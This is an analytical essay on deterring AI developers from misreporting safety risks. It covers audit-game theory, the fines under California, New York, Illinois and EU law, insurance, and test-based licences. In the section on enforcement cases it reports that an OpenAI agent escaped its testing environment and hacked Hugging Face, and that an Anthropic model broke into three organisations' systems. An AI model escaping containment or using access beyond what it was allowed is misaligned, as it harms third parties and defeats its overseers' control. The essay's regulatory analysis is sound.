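The regulator can save more money by letting the report affect the chance of an audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor who cannot see how well a firm has done unless someone pays for an audit. When each report must either always or never trigger an audit, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum without an audit, but if it says it cannot pay, it is audited and pays less. Audits follow reports of poor results because a firm that wants to pay less would exaggerate its losses.

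The reports to suspect from AI developers are claims of low risk. If no developer gains by falsely reporting that its model is high-risk, auditing the developers that report high risk deters nobody from lying.

By the same reasoning, different claims need different audit rates. Suppose that a developer gains 60 from a false claim of low risk and 30 from a false claim of medium risk, the fine is 240, and audits are always correct. To deter false claims, the regulator needs to audit 25% of low-risk claims and 12.5% of medium-risk claims. If it audited 25% of both, it would spend more than necessary on auditing medium-risk claims.

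It would waste even more by auditing every low-risk claim, because the expected fine for a false one would then be 240, four times what the developer stands to gain. Townsend used this kind of slack to show that random audits can be better than certain ones. In his example with two possible returns, a firm that has done well strictly prefers honesty when every bad report is audited. The investor can therefore lower the probability of an audit a little without tempting the firm to lie, and the saving makes the firm better off without making the investor worse off.

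The audits have to be unpredictable for this to work. If the regulator checked a quarter of developers each year in a published rotation, the other three quarters would know they could misreport safely until their turn came.

### Rewards for developers that pass

In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) consider a tax collector who does not know how much each taxpayer owns. For each level of reported wealth, the collector sets a payment, a probability of an audit and a payment to collect after an audit. Taxpayers cannot pay more than they own, so the collector cannot rely on unlimited fines.

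They found that under the most efficient schemes, the collector asks for more from people who report more wealth, audits them less, and never audits those who report the most. In one example with three levels of wealth, the collector audits 60% of the lowest reports and 20% of the middle ones. Taxpayers who pass an audit get back some or all of what they paid, so honest people would rather be audited.

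The rebate helps because only honest taxpayers can collect it. The collector can raise the initial payment and return more after an audit without changing an honest taxpayer's average bill. A richer taxpayer who imitates the honest one faces the higher initial payment and loses everything if audited. Border and Sobel note that honest taxpayers still prefer to be audited when taxpayers dislike risk.

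The regulator can also pay a reward *R* to each developer that passes an audit. A misreporting developer that fails then loses the reward as well as paying the fine, so the deterrence condition becomes (*p* − *f*)(*F* + *R*) ≥ *G*. A dollar of reward deters misreporting as much as a dollar of fine, but it makes joining more attractive, whereas a fine makes it less attractive.

This can fix the case in the last row of the earlier table. The detection rate is 8%, the false-positive rate is 5% and the regulator audits half of all developers, so an honest developer has a 45% chance of being audited and passing. A fine of 1,960 and a reward of 40 add up to the 2,000 needed for deterrence. The honest developer expects to pay 98 in mistaken fines and receive 18 in rewards. The net loss of 80 cancels its profit of 80, leaving it no worse off than if it had not joined. A flat subsidy of 20 to everyone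 who joined would also have let the honest developer break even, at a slightly higher cost.

Large rewards have much the same problem as Becker's large fines. In Border and Sobel's example, the collector always does a little better by offering a larger reward with a smaller probability, so there is no best scheme unless something limits the reward. They point out that people would eventually stop believing such offers as the rewards grew.

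### Many reports and few auditors

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) work out how to audit a large population whose members all want to claim the same few valuable categories. Their examples come from credit and welfare benefits, including an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The agency announces how often it will audit each kind of claim, and the applicants respond. Where several patterns of response are possible, they assume the one that is worst for the agency, so the agency is guaranteed to do at least as well as their results state.

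In the model, a false claim is worth the payment for the claimed category minus the audit rate times the penalty, regardless of the applicant's true category. The agency chooses a value *u* and sets its audit rates so that no false claim is worth more than *u*. Applicants who can get more than *u* by telling the truth do so, and the rest lie. In the simulations, the agency audited the best-paid claims most often.

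AI developers would be paid the most for claiming that a model is low-risk, and the developers that lied would be those with the riskiest models. The agency can make everyone honest by setting *u* low enough, but this takes more audits, and the best policy sometimes tolerates lies because stopping them would cost more. That may be reasonable when a lie costs the government one undeserved payment, but it is much harder to accept when the lie puts a dangerous model on the market. If the agency included the harm from such a lie in the same calculation, the best policy would usually involve more audits.

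Das and colleagues also found that an optimal audit rate may not exist. In their example, half of the applicants belong to a low category that pays 1 and half to a high category that pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. Someone in the low category gains 1 by lying, so honesty is strictly better once the agency audits more than 25% of high claims. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the agency's payoff is almost 1.875. At exactly 25%, lying and honesty are equally good for applicants in the low category. In the worst case they all lie, and the agency's payoff falls to 0.25. The agency can therefore always save a little more money by lowering the rate closer to 25%, but it risks that fall if it reaches 25%. A regulator of AI developers should set its fine somewhat above the floor, because a fine exactly at the floor would carry the same risk.

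A larger penalty never hurts the agency in this model, because the agency can reduce its audits in proportion, which leaves everyone's incentives the same and costs less. This is Becker's argument again, and it holds here for a fine of any size because the audits make no errors and nobody can leave the scheme. False positives and a participation constraint would put a ceiling on the fine.

Das and colleagues show that the agency can't improve the best result it can guarantee by looking at all the claims before deciding how many to audit, even though an unusually large number of high claims would suggest that many were false. This holds when each audit has a fixed cost, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments from one category to the next.

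The number of claims matters more when the agency can carry out only a limited number of audits. In the two-category example, suppose it can audit 20% of the population and audits only high claims. If everyone is honest, half of the population makes high claims and the agency audits 40% of them, which is enough to keep people honest. If everyone claims to be in the high category, it audits only 20% of them, which is too few. Lying is then the best choice for each applicant because so many others are lying. Das and colleagues show that if the agency can audit less than a certain share of the population, 25% in this example, it cannot rule out this outcome however it distributes its audits.

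AI regulators could face the same problem if many developers released models at once and all claimed low risk. But the model assumes a population so large that no single person affects the audit rate, which doesn't fit the few companies that build the most advanced AI models. Das and colleagues leave small populations and imperfect audits to future work.

### The commitment problem

A regulator that announces an audit rate must also keep to it. But if the threat of audits makes every developer honest, the regulator knows in advance that its audits will find nothing, which gives it a reason to skip them. Border and Sobel note that the collector in their scheme has a second reason to skip an audit, because it must also pay the rebate if it audits.

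Suppose the regulator decides whether to audit only after it receives a report. An audit costs the regulator 5 and is always accurate. Catching a misreport is worth 50 to the regulator because it prevents harm. The developer still gains 60 from misreporting, and the fine, which goes to the treasury, is 240.

Neither always auditing nor never auditing is a stable policy for the regulator. If it audited every report, developers would be honest, and the regulator would stop paying for audits. If it never audited, developers would all misreport, and the regulator would start auditing. In equilibrium, the regulator therefore audits at random and developers misreport at random, which each side will do only if its two options are equally good for it.

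Let *a* be the share of reports that the regulator audits and *x* the share of developers that misreport. Write *K* for the cost of an audit and *B* for the benefit of catching a misreport. The two conditions are:

- A developer is indifferent between honesty and misreporting if *aF* = *G*, so *a* = *G*/*F* = 60/240 = 25%.
- The regulator is indifferent between auditing and not auditing if *xB* = *K*, so *x* = *K*/*B* = 5/50 = 10%.

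The fine appears only in the condition that sets the audit rate. If the legislature doubles the fine to 480, the regulator audits 12.5% of reports instead of 25%, and 10% of developers still misreport. Developers may well become more honest at first, but the regulator then finds fewer misreports and cuts back its audits, and the misreporting rate returns to 10%.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, derived this result for police and speeding drivers and applied it to regulated industries. He argued that economists who expected higher fines to reduce crime had treated the police as a risk that stays the same whatever people do. In his model, rewards for obeying the law have no lasting effect on offences either. In the example, a subsidy that halved the gain from misreporting would halve the audit rate and leave *x* at 10%.

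The regulator's costs are much lower if it can commit to an audit rate. If it commits to auditing slightly more than 25% of reports, every developer will be honest and the audits will cost about 1.25 per developer. Without commitment, the expected cost of audits and undetected misreports together is 5 per developer. Doubling the fine would halve the cost of the committed policy but would not lower costs for a regulator that cannot commit. Becker's advice to replace audits with higher fines is therefore sound only for a regulator that will carry out the remaining audits.

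The evidence on whether heavier penalties deter is mixed, and it concerns ordinary crime. Becker cited estimates from American states that more likely conviction and heavier punishment both reduced offences. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm a deterrent effect. He took this as indirect support for his model, but the evidence could also be weak because penalties do deter and the effect is hard to measure.

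His result also depends on what the regulator gains from an audit. If the agency kept the fines, catching a misreport would be worth 290 to it in the example, and the rate of misreporting would fall to 5/290, or about 1.7%. A higher fine would then reduce misreporting further, but it would also give the agency a financial reason to fine honest developers.

Tsebelis concluded that a government that wants fewer violations should change the enforcer's payoffs instead of the offender's. Since *x* = *K*/*B*, halving the cost of an audit halves the rate of misreporting. A government could lower that cost by requiring AI developers to keep logs in a standard format that auditors can check quickly. Paying auditors a bonus for each misreport they catch would also reduce misreporting but could never eliminate it, because auditors motivated by bonuses would stop checking if there were no misreports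 to catch.

The regulator can also try to make its promise credible. A statute could fix the number of audits each year, so that skipping them would break the law. Dealing with the same few developers every year may also help the regulator. If it catches one, it can audit that developer constantly for years, and this prospect works like a larger fine. If the regulator became known as lenient, it would face the consequences at every later release.

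Border and Sobel suggested that the brigands could swear by a vengeful god, or set up a bureaucracy whose officials had reasons to carry out the audits even when the brigands would rather save the money. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989) showed that the bureaucratic solution can work for income tax. In its model, the government lets a manager set audit policy and bases the manager's pay on totals that the public can observe. This achieves everything that full commitment would, whereas the government does worse if it keeps control of the audits and promises to meet targets for the same totals. An AI regulator could likewise give its audits to a separate office, but with only a few developers to audit, one unusual case could distort the totals that determine the manager's pay.

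## How large a penalty can be: legal caps, insolvency and insurance

In the audit example, the smallest fine that made honesty the best choice was $240 million. No American state can fine a developer that much for one false report about an AI model. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, and similar laws in New York and Illinois allow at most $3 million. The European Union can fine a large developer far more, but no government can collect more than a developer owns.

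### Four laws and their fines

The three state laws fine only large developers, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), such a company must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how well it follows its own safety framework. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

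The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat most of these duties almost word for word but shorten the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines for companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU.

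| Law | Conduct covered | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | False statements, missing documents, unreported incidents, breaking one's own framework | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | In force from January 1, 2027 |
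| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a missing audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | State attorney general | False statements from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Breach of a developer's duties; incorrect, incomplete or misleading information; refusing access to a model | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |

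In early December 2026, only California and the EU can fine a developer under these laws. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives the Illinois date for false statements, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the European dates.

The state laws excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. This protects honest developers from fines for ordinary mistakes, which lowers the false-positive rate. It probably also lowers the detection rate, because a developer that lied can claim good faith. European fines similarly require intent or negligence.

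The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone, which may be why SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack. The deadlines depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start, at the latest, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a developer there gains less by putting off a conclusion.

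Legislators in both states had considered larger fines. The changes to California's SB 53 included the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its maximums from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. The governor signed that amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

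### Complaints and investigations so far

The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also operate autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute points to a weakness in the law, since a developer that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make them vague.

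Most of the later cases concern incidents during testing. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, several state attorneys general complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had not confirmed that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation the same month and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

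California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI had already asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

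The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI rules (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) then reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had broken into the systems of three other organisations. The two developers had volunteered some documents before the formal requests, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover testing, in which case the size of the European fine would be irrelevant to these two cases.

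None of these cases appears to have led to a fine so far. A European fine may not come soon, because the European Commission says it prefers technical discussions with developers and would use its formal powers when those discussions are not enough.

### What $1 million can deter

The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $109 million a day, so a $1 million fine equals about 13 minutes of revenue and a $3 million fine about 40 minutes. New York's original maximum of $30 million would have equalled less than seven hours of revenue.

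When the regulator catches every misreport and never fines an honest developer, the deterrence condition requires only that the fine be at least as large as the gain from misreporting. If a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 1%, each day of delay costs the company about $1.1 million in sales. A developer of that size that hid a bad test result to avoid a month's delay would keep about $33 million in sales and pay a $1 million fine. The developer would come out ahead even if only a tenth of those sales were profit after the cost of serving customers.

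The same arithmetic applies to a developer that skips $5 million of safety tests, or hides an incident to save a $20 million contract. With perfect detection, a $1 million fine deters only gains below $1 million. If the regulator catches one misreport in ten, the fine deters only gains below $100,000. A fine of this size can get a developer to publish a document it has neglected to write, but not a result that would delay a major release.

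However, the maximum applies to each violation, and the state laws do not define how to count violations. A prosecutor might treat every false sentence, or every day of silence, as a separate violation. According to Fortune's account of the February complaint, penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on the breach's severity and duration. To take away the $33 million in the example, California would need to prove 33 violations and win the maximum for each, while New York would need to do the same for 12.

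### Percentage fines, reputation and lawsuits

The European maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days of sales, so it grows with the company. For a developer with $20 billion in sales last year, the maximum is $600 million. In the audit example, the developer gained $60 million by misreporting, and the false-positive rate was 5%. A $600 million fine would deter that developer if the detection rate were at least 15%, but a $1 million fine would not deter it at any detection rate.

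The percentage applies to turnover in the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing companies. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was almost triple that of a year earlier. If a company's revenue triples in a year, 3% of the old figure is 1% of the new one, or less than four days of sales. Turnover is also a poor measure of what a developer gains from misreporting. A start-up with no sales but a very high valuation could be fined at most €15 million for hiding a result that would have ended its next funding round. A conglomerate that earns most of its money from other products risks a much larger fine than a specialised AI company for the same misreport.

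Publicity can cost a developer more than the fine, but it doesn't always encourage honesty. Suppose a developer would lose $50 million in business by disclosing an incident, and $80 million if customers discovered a cover-up. If the chance of discovery is 30%, concealment costs $24 million on average, so the developer keeps quiet. Disclosure would be cheaper only if a discovered cover-up cost more than about $167 million. Customers also have less reason to leave when the people harmed are strangers.

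Courts can award damages and issue injunctions in addition to the statutory fines. The New York and Illinois laws give private citizens no right to sue for violations, and in California only the attorney general can sue for the fine. But all three laws leave other legal remedies in place, so victims can still claim damages under ordinary law, and the $1 million limit does not apply to those damages. The four organisations that sued five AI companies over incidents with agents are asking for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

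Damages deter concealment less reliably than they deter accidents. A developer that hides a dangerous result owes no damages if no accident follows, even though it took the same risk as a developer whose model did harm. Only a penalty for the misreport itself applies when no accident happens, and the American laws set a low cap on that penalty.

### The judgment-proof problem

A company that cannot pay the full penalty or damages is called judgment-proof. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company has too little reason to take care, because it ignores any harm beyond what it can pay. It also has too little reason to buy liability insurance, since the premium would cover losses its victims would otherwise bear.

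This problem can make the two-track menu from the earlier example fail. The risky developer in that example had a 10% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, so it expected to pay $100 million for accidents on the fast track. It therefore chose to spend $40 million on the slow track.

Now suppose the risky developer can lose at most $300 million. It expects to pay 10% of that, or $30 million, which is less than the $40 million for the slow track. It therefore chooses the fast track, even though its beliefs are accurate and the expected damage is still $100 million. It would choose the slow track only if it could lose at least $400 million.

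The regulator can fix this menu by charging a flat fee for the fast track. If the safe developer can also lose at most $300 million, it expects to pay $3 million for accidents. With a fee between $10 million and $37 million, the safe developer would still choose the fast track and the risky one would choose the slow track. This range is $27 million wide, or 9% of what each developer can lose, because their accident risks differ by nine percentage points. If each could lose only $50 million, the range would shrink to $4.5 million. As assets shrink, the fast track becomes worth almost the same to safe and risky developers, and a menu can no longer separate them.

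The liability rule also affects whether a developer takes precautions. Suppose that $20 million of repairs would halve the risky developer's chance of an accident to 5%. They would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, so they are worth making. If the developer is liable for every accident but can lose only $300 million, the repairs reduce its expected loss by just $15 million, so it skips them. If it is liable only when negligent, making the repairs frees it from liability and saves it an expected $30 million, so it makes them. But the court then has to find out whether the developer made the repairs, and a dishonest developer will try to hide that it didn't.

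Even the largest AI companies could be unable to pay for the harm they cause. They could survive a $1 billion judgment, but that is only the minimum for catastrophic damage under the state laws, and the harm from an engineered pandemic could exceed the value of any company. A smaller judgment could still exceed the assets of a subsidiary that a developer had set up to release a risky model.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

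A government could require every developer on the fast track to buy insurance that covers the full $1 billion. The premium then confronts the developer with harm that it could not pay for itself. The results, in millions of dollars, depend on what the insurer knows:

| Situation | Safe developer's expected cost, fast track | Risky developer's expected cost, fast track | Choice when the slow track costs 40 | Repairs plus expected harm, for one developer of each type |
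|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay in full | 10 | 100 | Safe fast, risky slow | 50 |
| Each can lose at most 300 | 3 | 30 | Both fast | 110 |
| Insured, insurer can tell the types apart | 10 | 100 | Safe fast, risky slow | 50 |
| Insured, insurer cannot tell them apart | 55 | 55 | Both slow | 80 |

An insurer that can tell the types apart charges each developer its expected damage, which restores the original menu. Compulsory insurance also corrects for a developer's overconfidence, which liability alone could not do. In the earlier example, a risky developer that thought its risk was 2% chose the fast track. With compulsory insurance, its premium is based on the insurer's estimate, so its own overconfidence no longer matters unless the insurer shares it.

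An insurer that cannot tell the two types apart has to charge both the same premium. If the types are equally common, the fair premium is the average of 10 and 100, or 55, and both developers prefer the slow track. The safe developer then spends 40 to prevent an expected harm of only 10, but this is still better than both developers taking the fast track without insurance.

This depends on how many developers are safe. If more than two-thirds are, the average premium falls below 40 and everyone takes the fast track. With 80% safe developers, for example, the premium is 28. Victims would get compensation in that case, but the risky developers would skip the repairs as they did without insurance, and the safe developers would pay part of the risky ones' premiums.

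The insurer might try to separate safe developers from risky ones with a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays itself. Suppose a policy priced for safe developers has a deductible of 300 and covers the remaining 700 of damage for a premium of 7. A risky developer that buys it pays the premium and expects to pay another 30 through the deductible, for a total of 37. That is still less than 40, so it pretends to be safe. A deductible of about 333 would stop it, but its assets are too small to pay that much. The method could work for a developer with slightly larger assets.

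With a performance bond, the developer deposits money before release and loses it after an accident or a proven misreport. The money is still there when harm appears, even if the company has paid out its profits to shareholders. The developer can also lose the deposit for a misreport that has not yet hurt anyone. But a company worth $300 million cannot deposit $1 billion of its own. It would need a guarantor, who, like an insurer, would have trouble telling safe developers from risky ones. A bond also ties up money that an honest developer could have used elsewhere, which is hardest on small companies. And a mistaken finding of misreporting would cost an honest developer its deposit.

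### When insurers reduce harm

The table assumes that buying insurance doesn't change how careful a developer is, but a fully insured company has less reason to prevent accidents, which is the moral hazard problem again. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research.

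Insurers can push customers to be careful by charging riskier customers more, monitoring their behaviour, making cover conditional on safety practices, and refusing to pay when a customer has broken the terms. Some also fund safety research or lobby for stricter regulation. Insurance reduces harm overall if these efforts prevent more harm than the cover causes.

Trout first asks what insurance could correct, because an insurer can add little where companies are already careful enough. Trout expects less benefit for small risks and for accidents that hurt customers, since the market already punishes companies for those. Insurance could help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Trout finds AI companies racing for market share and underinvesting in safety research that would also benefit their rivals. Founders tend to be overconfident, and one severe accident could damage the whole industry's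 reputation.

Insurers would not necessarily make developers manage risk better, because their record is mixed. Some have enforced safety codes and audited their customers' risk management. Others have set premiums too low in order to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information to avoid liability. Encouraging customers to hide information is especially worrying for a regulator that wants honest reports, because the insurer would be advising the developer on what not to write down.

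Trout concludes that the best arrangement for AI is a single specialised insurer that covers a few major developers against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, which its customers own. With no rivals, the insurer would not need to underprice risk to win customers, and the members of a mutual would have a reason to monitor one another because each would help pay for the others' accidents. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear without a government mandate. The mandate should also bar pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that insures itself is no better able to pay.

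This argument is theoretical and draws on other industries, so it may not hold for AI. Insurers set prices largely from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The members of a mutual would also share an interest in keeping embarrassing incidents quiet. A large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer too, so the judgment-proof problem would return at a higher level of damage.

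Compensating victims also conflicts with rewarding honesty. If the insurer can refuse to pay after finding that a developer lied on its application, the developer has a strong reason to tell the truth, but its victims may get nothing when it lies. If the insurer must pay the victims anyway, they are protected, but the developer risks less by lying. A law could require the insurer to pay the victims and then let it recover the money from the developer, but the insurer could recover only what the developer has left.

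Unlike the regulator in the audit game, an insurer has a strong financial reason to keep checking even when an audit seems likely to find nothing. If it charges a risky developer the safe developer's premium, it loses an expected $90 million on the policy.

### Penalties other than money

If the fine for breaking a ban is small, a company can treat it as the price of doing what is banned. For example, New York's law bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists the company's owners and contacts. The specified penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, which OpenAI earns in less than a second, plus any unpaid fees.

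A regulator could instead suspend the model's release until the developer complied. The developer's loss would then grow with the model's value, whatever the legal limit on fines. In the EU, the AI Office can already ask a provider to restrict the availability of a model, withdraw it or recall it, according to the European Commission. California's attorney general, by contrast, used negotiations over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 to obtain a concession that the company would prioritise safety, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

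Suspension deters a company with little cash if it expects large future sales. But it cannot cost the company more than its business is worth, so a developer close to failure may still risk misreporting. The greater advantage of suspension is that it can prevent the harm as well as punish the misreport. That advantage disappears if the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, because nobody can recall the copies.

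Mistaken penalties do more harm when they are not fines. If a regulator wrongly fines 5% of honest developers $240 million each, an honest developer's expected loss is $12 million, but the treasury gains the same amount and can refund it if the mistake comes to light. If the regulator wrongly suspends them instead, and each suspension costs the developer $240 million and its customers another $100 million, the expected loss to developers and customers together is $17 million per honest developer, and nobody receives it. Some customers may also switch to a less safe rival. A regulator may therefore hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals or banks depend on, and a developer that expects this has less reason to fear suspension.

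Governments can also penalise the people who run the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida's lawsuit of June 2026 names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company, and alleges that they ignored safety warnings and concealed serious risks. Personal liability matters because a fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders. A manager who earns a bonus for launching on time, and who will have left before any accident, may be willing to risk the company's money. Personal fines are limited because a manager can pay even less than the company, but prison and industry bans do not depend on wealth.

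Such penalties carry a high risk of injustice, because the person who signed a report may not have known what others left out of it. Most people also fear a small chance of prison more than a company fears a small chance of a fine. Honest managers may therefore delay useful models or refuse to sign safety reports. Others may avoid ordering tests whose results they would have to disclose. A law can reduce that temptation by punishing failure to run a required test as severely as falsely reporting its result.

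## Licences and prizes that depend on test results

A fine comes after the misreport, when the developer may be unable to pay it. A regulator can avoid that problem by collecting a fee before it tests a model and letting the developer earn the money back through good results. A developer that expects bad results then has a reason not to apply. The regulator can also offer a prize to developers whose models do better than the rules require.

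### An approval test as a bet

Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, developed the idea for drug regulation. They consider a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that does not. In their example, a clinical trial costs $10 million. An ineffective drug passes 5% of the time by chance, and an effective one passes 80%.

If approval is worth $100 million, a company whose ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval expects a $10 million trial to return only $5 million, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the expected return is $50 million, so the company runs the trial even though it knows the drug is ineffective. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

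Let *C* be the cost of entering and *R* the most that approval can be worth. A company whose product should fail, but which passes with probability *α*, expects to make *αR* − *C*. It stays out if

*α* ≤ *C*/*R*.

If a trial costs $10 million and the market is worth $1 billion, the test must pass no more than 1% of bad products. This rate differs from an audit's false-positive rate, which is the share of honest developers it wrongly flags.

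Bates and colleagues applied the rule to simplified versions of American drug approval, assuming the final trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows what a company would expect to make, in millions of dollars, by testing a drug it knew to be a placebo.

| Standard of evidence | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
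|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −49 | −44 | 13 |
| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | 450 |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −1 | 444 | 4,900 |

A standard that deters bluffing for an ordinary drug can fail for a very profitable one. AI regulators would face the same problem, and it might be worse if safety tests cost less than clinical trials. If a model is worth $10 billion and its tests cost $1 million, the error rate would have to be 0.01% or lower to deter bluffing. The regulator could instead add an entry fee of $99 million and allow an error rate of 1%.

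The regulator does not need to know how many applicants are bad to use the rule. Bates and colleagues show that the schemes that satisfy the rule are exactly the ones with the best worst-case result for the public. If a scheme lets companies profit from bad products, so many such companies could apply that the scheme would do more harm than good. Bates and colleagues note that Tetenov reached a similar conclusion in 2016 for a regulator that chooses only the error rate.

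### Licences for AI models

Singh and colleagues adapt this scheme to AI. The developer pays the fee *C* and picks a licence from a menu. The regulator then tests the model, and the results determine how much the licence is worth, up to the cap *R*. For example, the results could set the highest price the developer may charge for its service.

Write *z* for the test results and π(*z*) for the value of the licence. A developer's type is the probability distribution that its model's results follow. The menu sorts developers perfectly if it meets two conditions:

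- For every non-compliant distribution *P* and every licence π on the menu, E*ₚ*[π(*z*)] ≤ *C*.
- For every compliant distribution *Q*, at least one licence on the menu has E*_Q*[π(*z*)] > *C*.

Here E means expected value. Under the first condition, non-compliant developers cannot expect to recover their fee, so they stay out. The second condition, the participation constraint, requires that compliant developers expect a profit.

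A licence's value divided by *R* is between 0 and 1, so the regulator can treat it as the probability that the developer passes a test and receives the full *R*. The first condition means that a non-compliant developer passes with probability at most *C*/*R*, and the second means that a compliant one can pass more often. The licence is therefore a statistical test with an error rate of *C*/*R*. The starting assumption is that the model is non-compliant, and the developer profits only if the results contradict this, so the developer bears the burden of proof.

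A licence's value can also grow gradually, like the winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the rules require a model to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests, the fee is $15 million, and the licence's value is capped at $250 million. A developer that believes its model refuses 95% could choose a licence that starts at $15 million and grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, with each refusal. Each failure to refuse would halve the value, since 0.05/0.10 is 0.5.

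For a model that refuses exactly 90% of requests, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the developer expects to get back no more than its fee. It expects less if the model refuses a smaller share. If the model refuses 190 of 200 requests, the licence would be worth $424 million without the cap, so the developer receives the maximum of $250 million. If it refuses 180, the licence is worth about $240,000 and the developer loses nearly all of its fee.

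Statisticians call this kind of score an e-value, which is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the model is non-compliant. Bates and colleagues show that every licence meeting the first condition pays an e-value multiplied by the fee. The regulator can therefore let a developer propose any licence, instead of writing out the whole menu, and check that a developer with a non-compliant model would not profit from it on average. In their basic model, a compliant developer that chooses freely picks an all-or-nothing licence, which pays *R* if the evidence is strong enough and zero otherwise.

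Other designs vary terms besides the licence's payout. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), each option on the menu has its own pass mark, reward and fee. In *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), developers must also say beforehand how large an improvement they expect, under a contract meant to make them do so honestly.

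### Developers that choose when to stop

An ordinary test has the wrong error rate if the developer can keep adding data and stop when the results happen to be favourable. In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) show how to prevent this by requiring the score to average at most 1 for a non-compliant developer under every stopping rule. The licence in the example meets this requirement because, for such a developer, each new request multiplies the licence's value by an average of at most 1, regardless of earlier results.

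The regulator can also pay the developer as its score rises. The chance that a non-compliant developer's score ever reaches *a* is at most 1/*a*, so paying such a developer *r* at that point costs the regulator at most *r*/*a* on average. The sum of *r*/*a* over all the payments must not exceed the fee. With a $15 million fee, the regulator could pay $15 million when the score first reaches 2 and another $60 million when it first reaches 8, because 15/2 + 60/8 = 15.

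This protects the regulator only if every test counts towards the score, so developers would again have to register their tests before running them.

### When perfect sorting is possible

The main theorem of Singh and colleagues identifies which requirements such a menu can enforce perfectly. Let *N* be the set of non-compliant result distributions. Then

perfect sorting is possible ⇔ *N* is closed and convex.

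The set *N* is convex if, whenever *P* and *P′* are in *N*, every mixture *λP* + (1 − *λ*)*P′* with *λ* between 0 and 1 is also in *N*. It is closed if it includes its boundary, so a model exactly at the limit counts as non-compliant.

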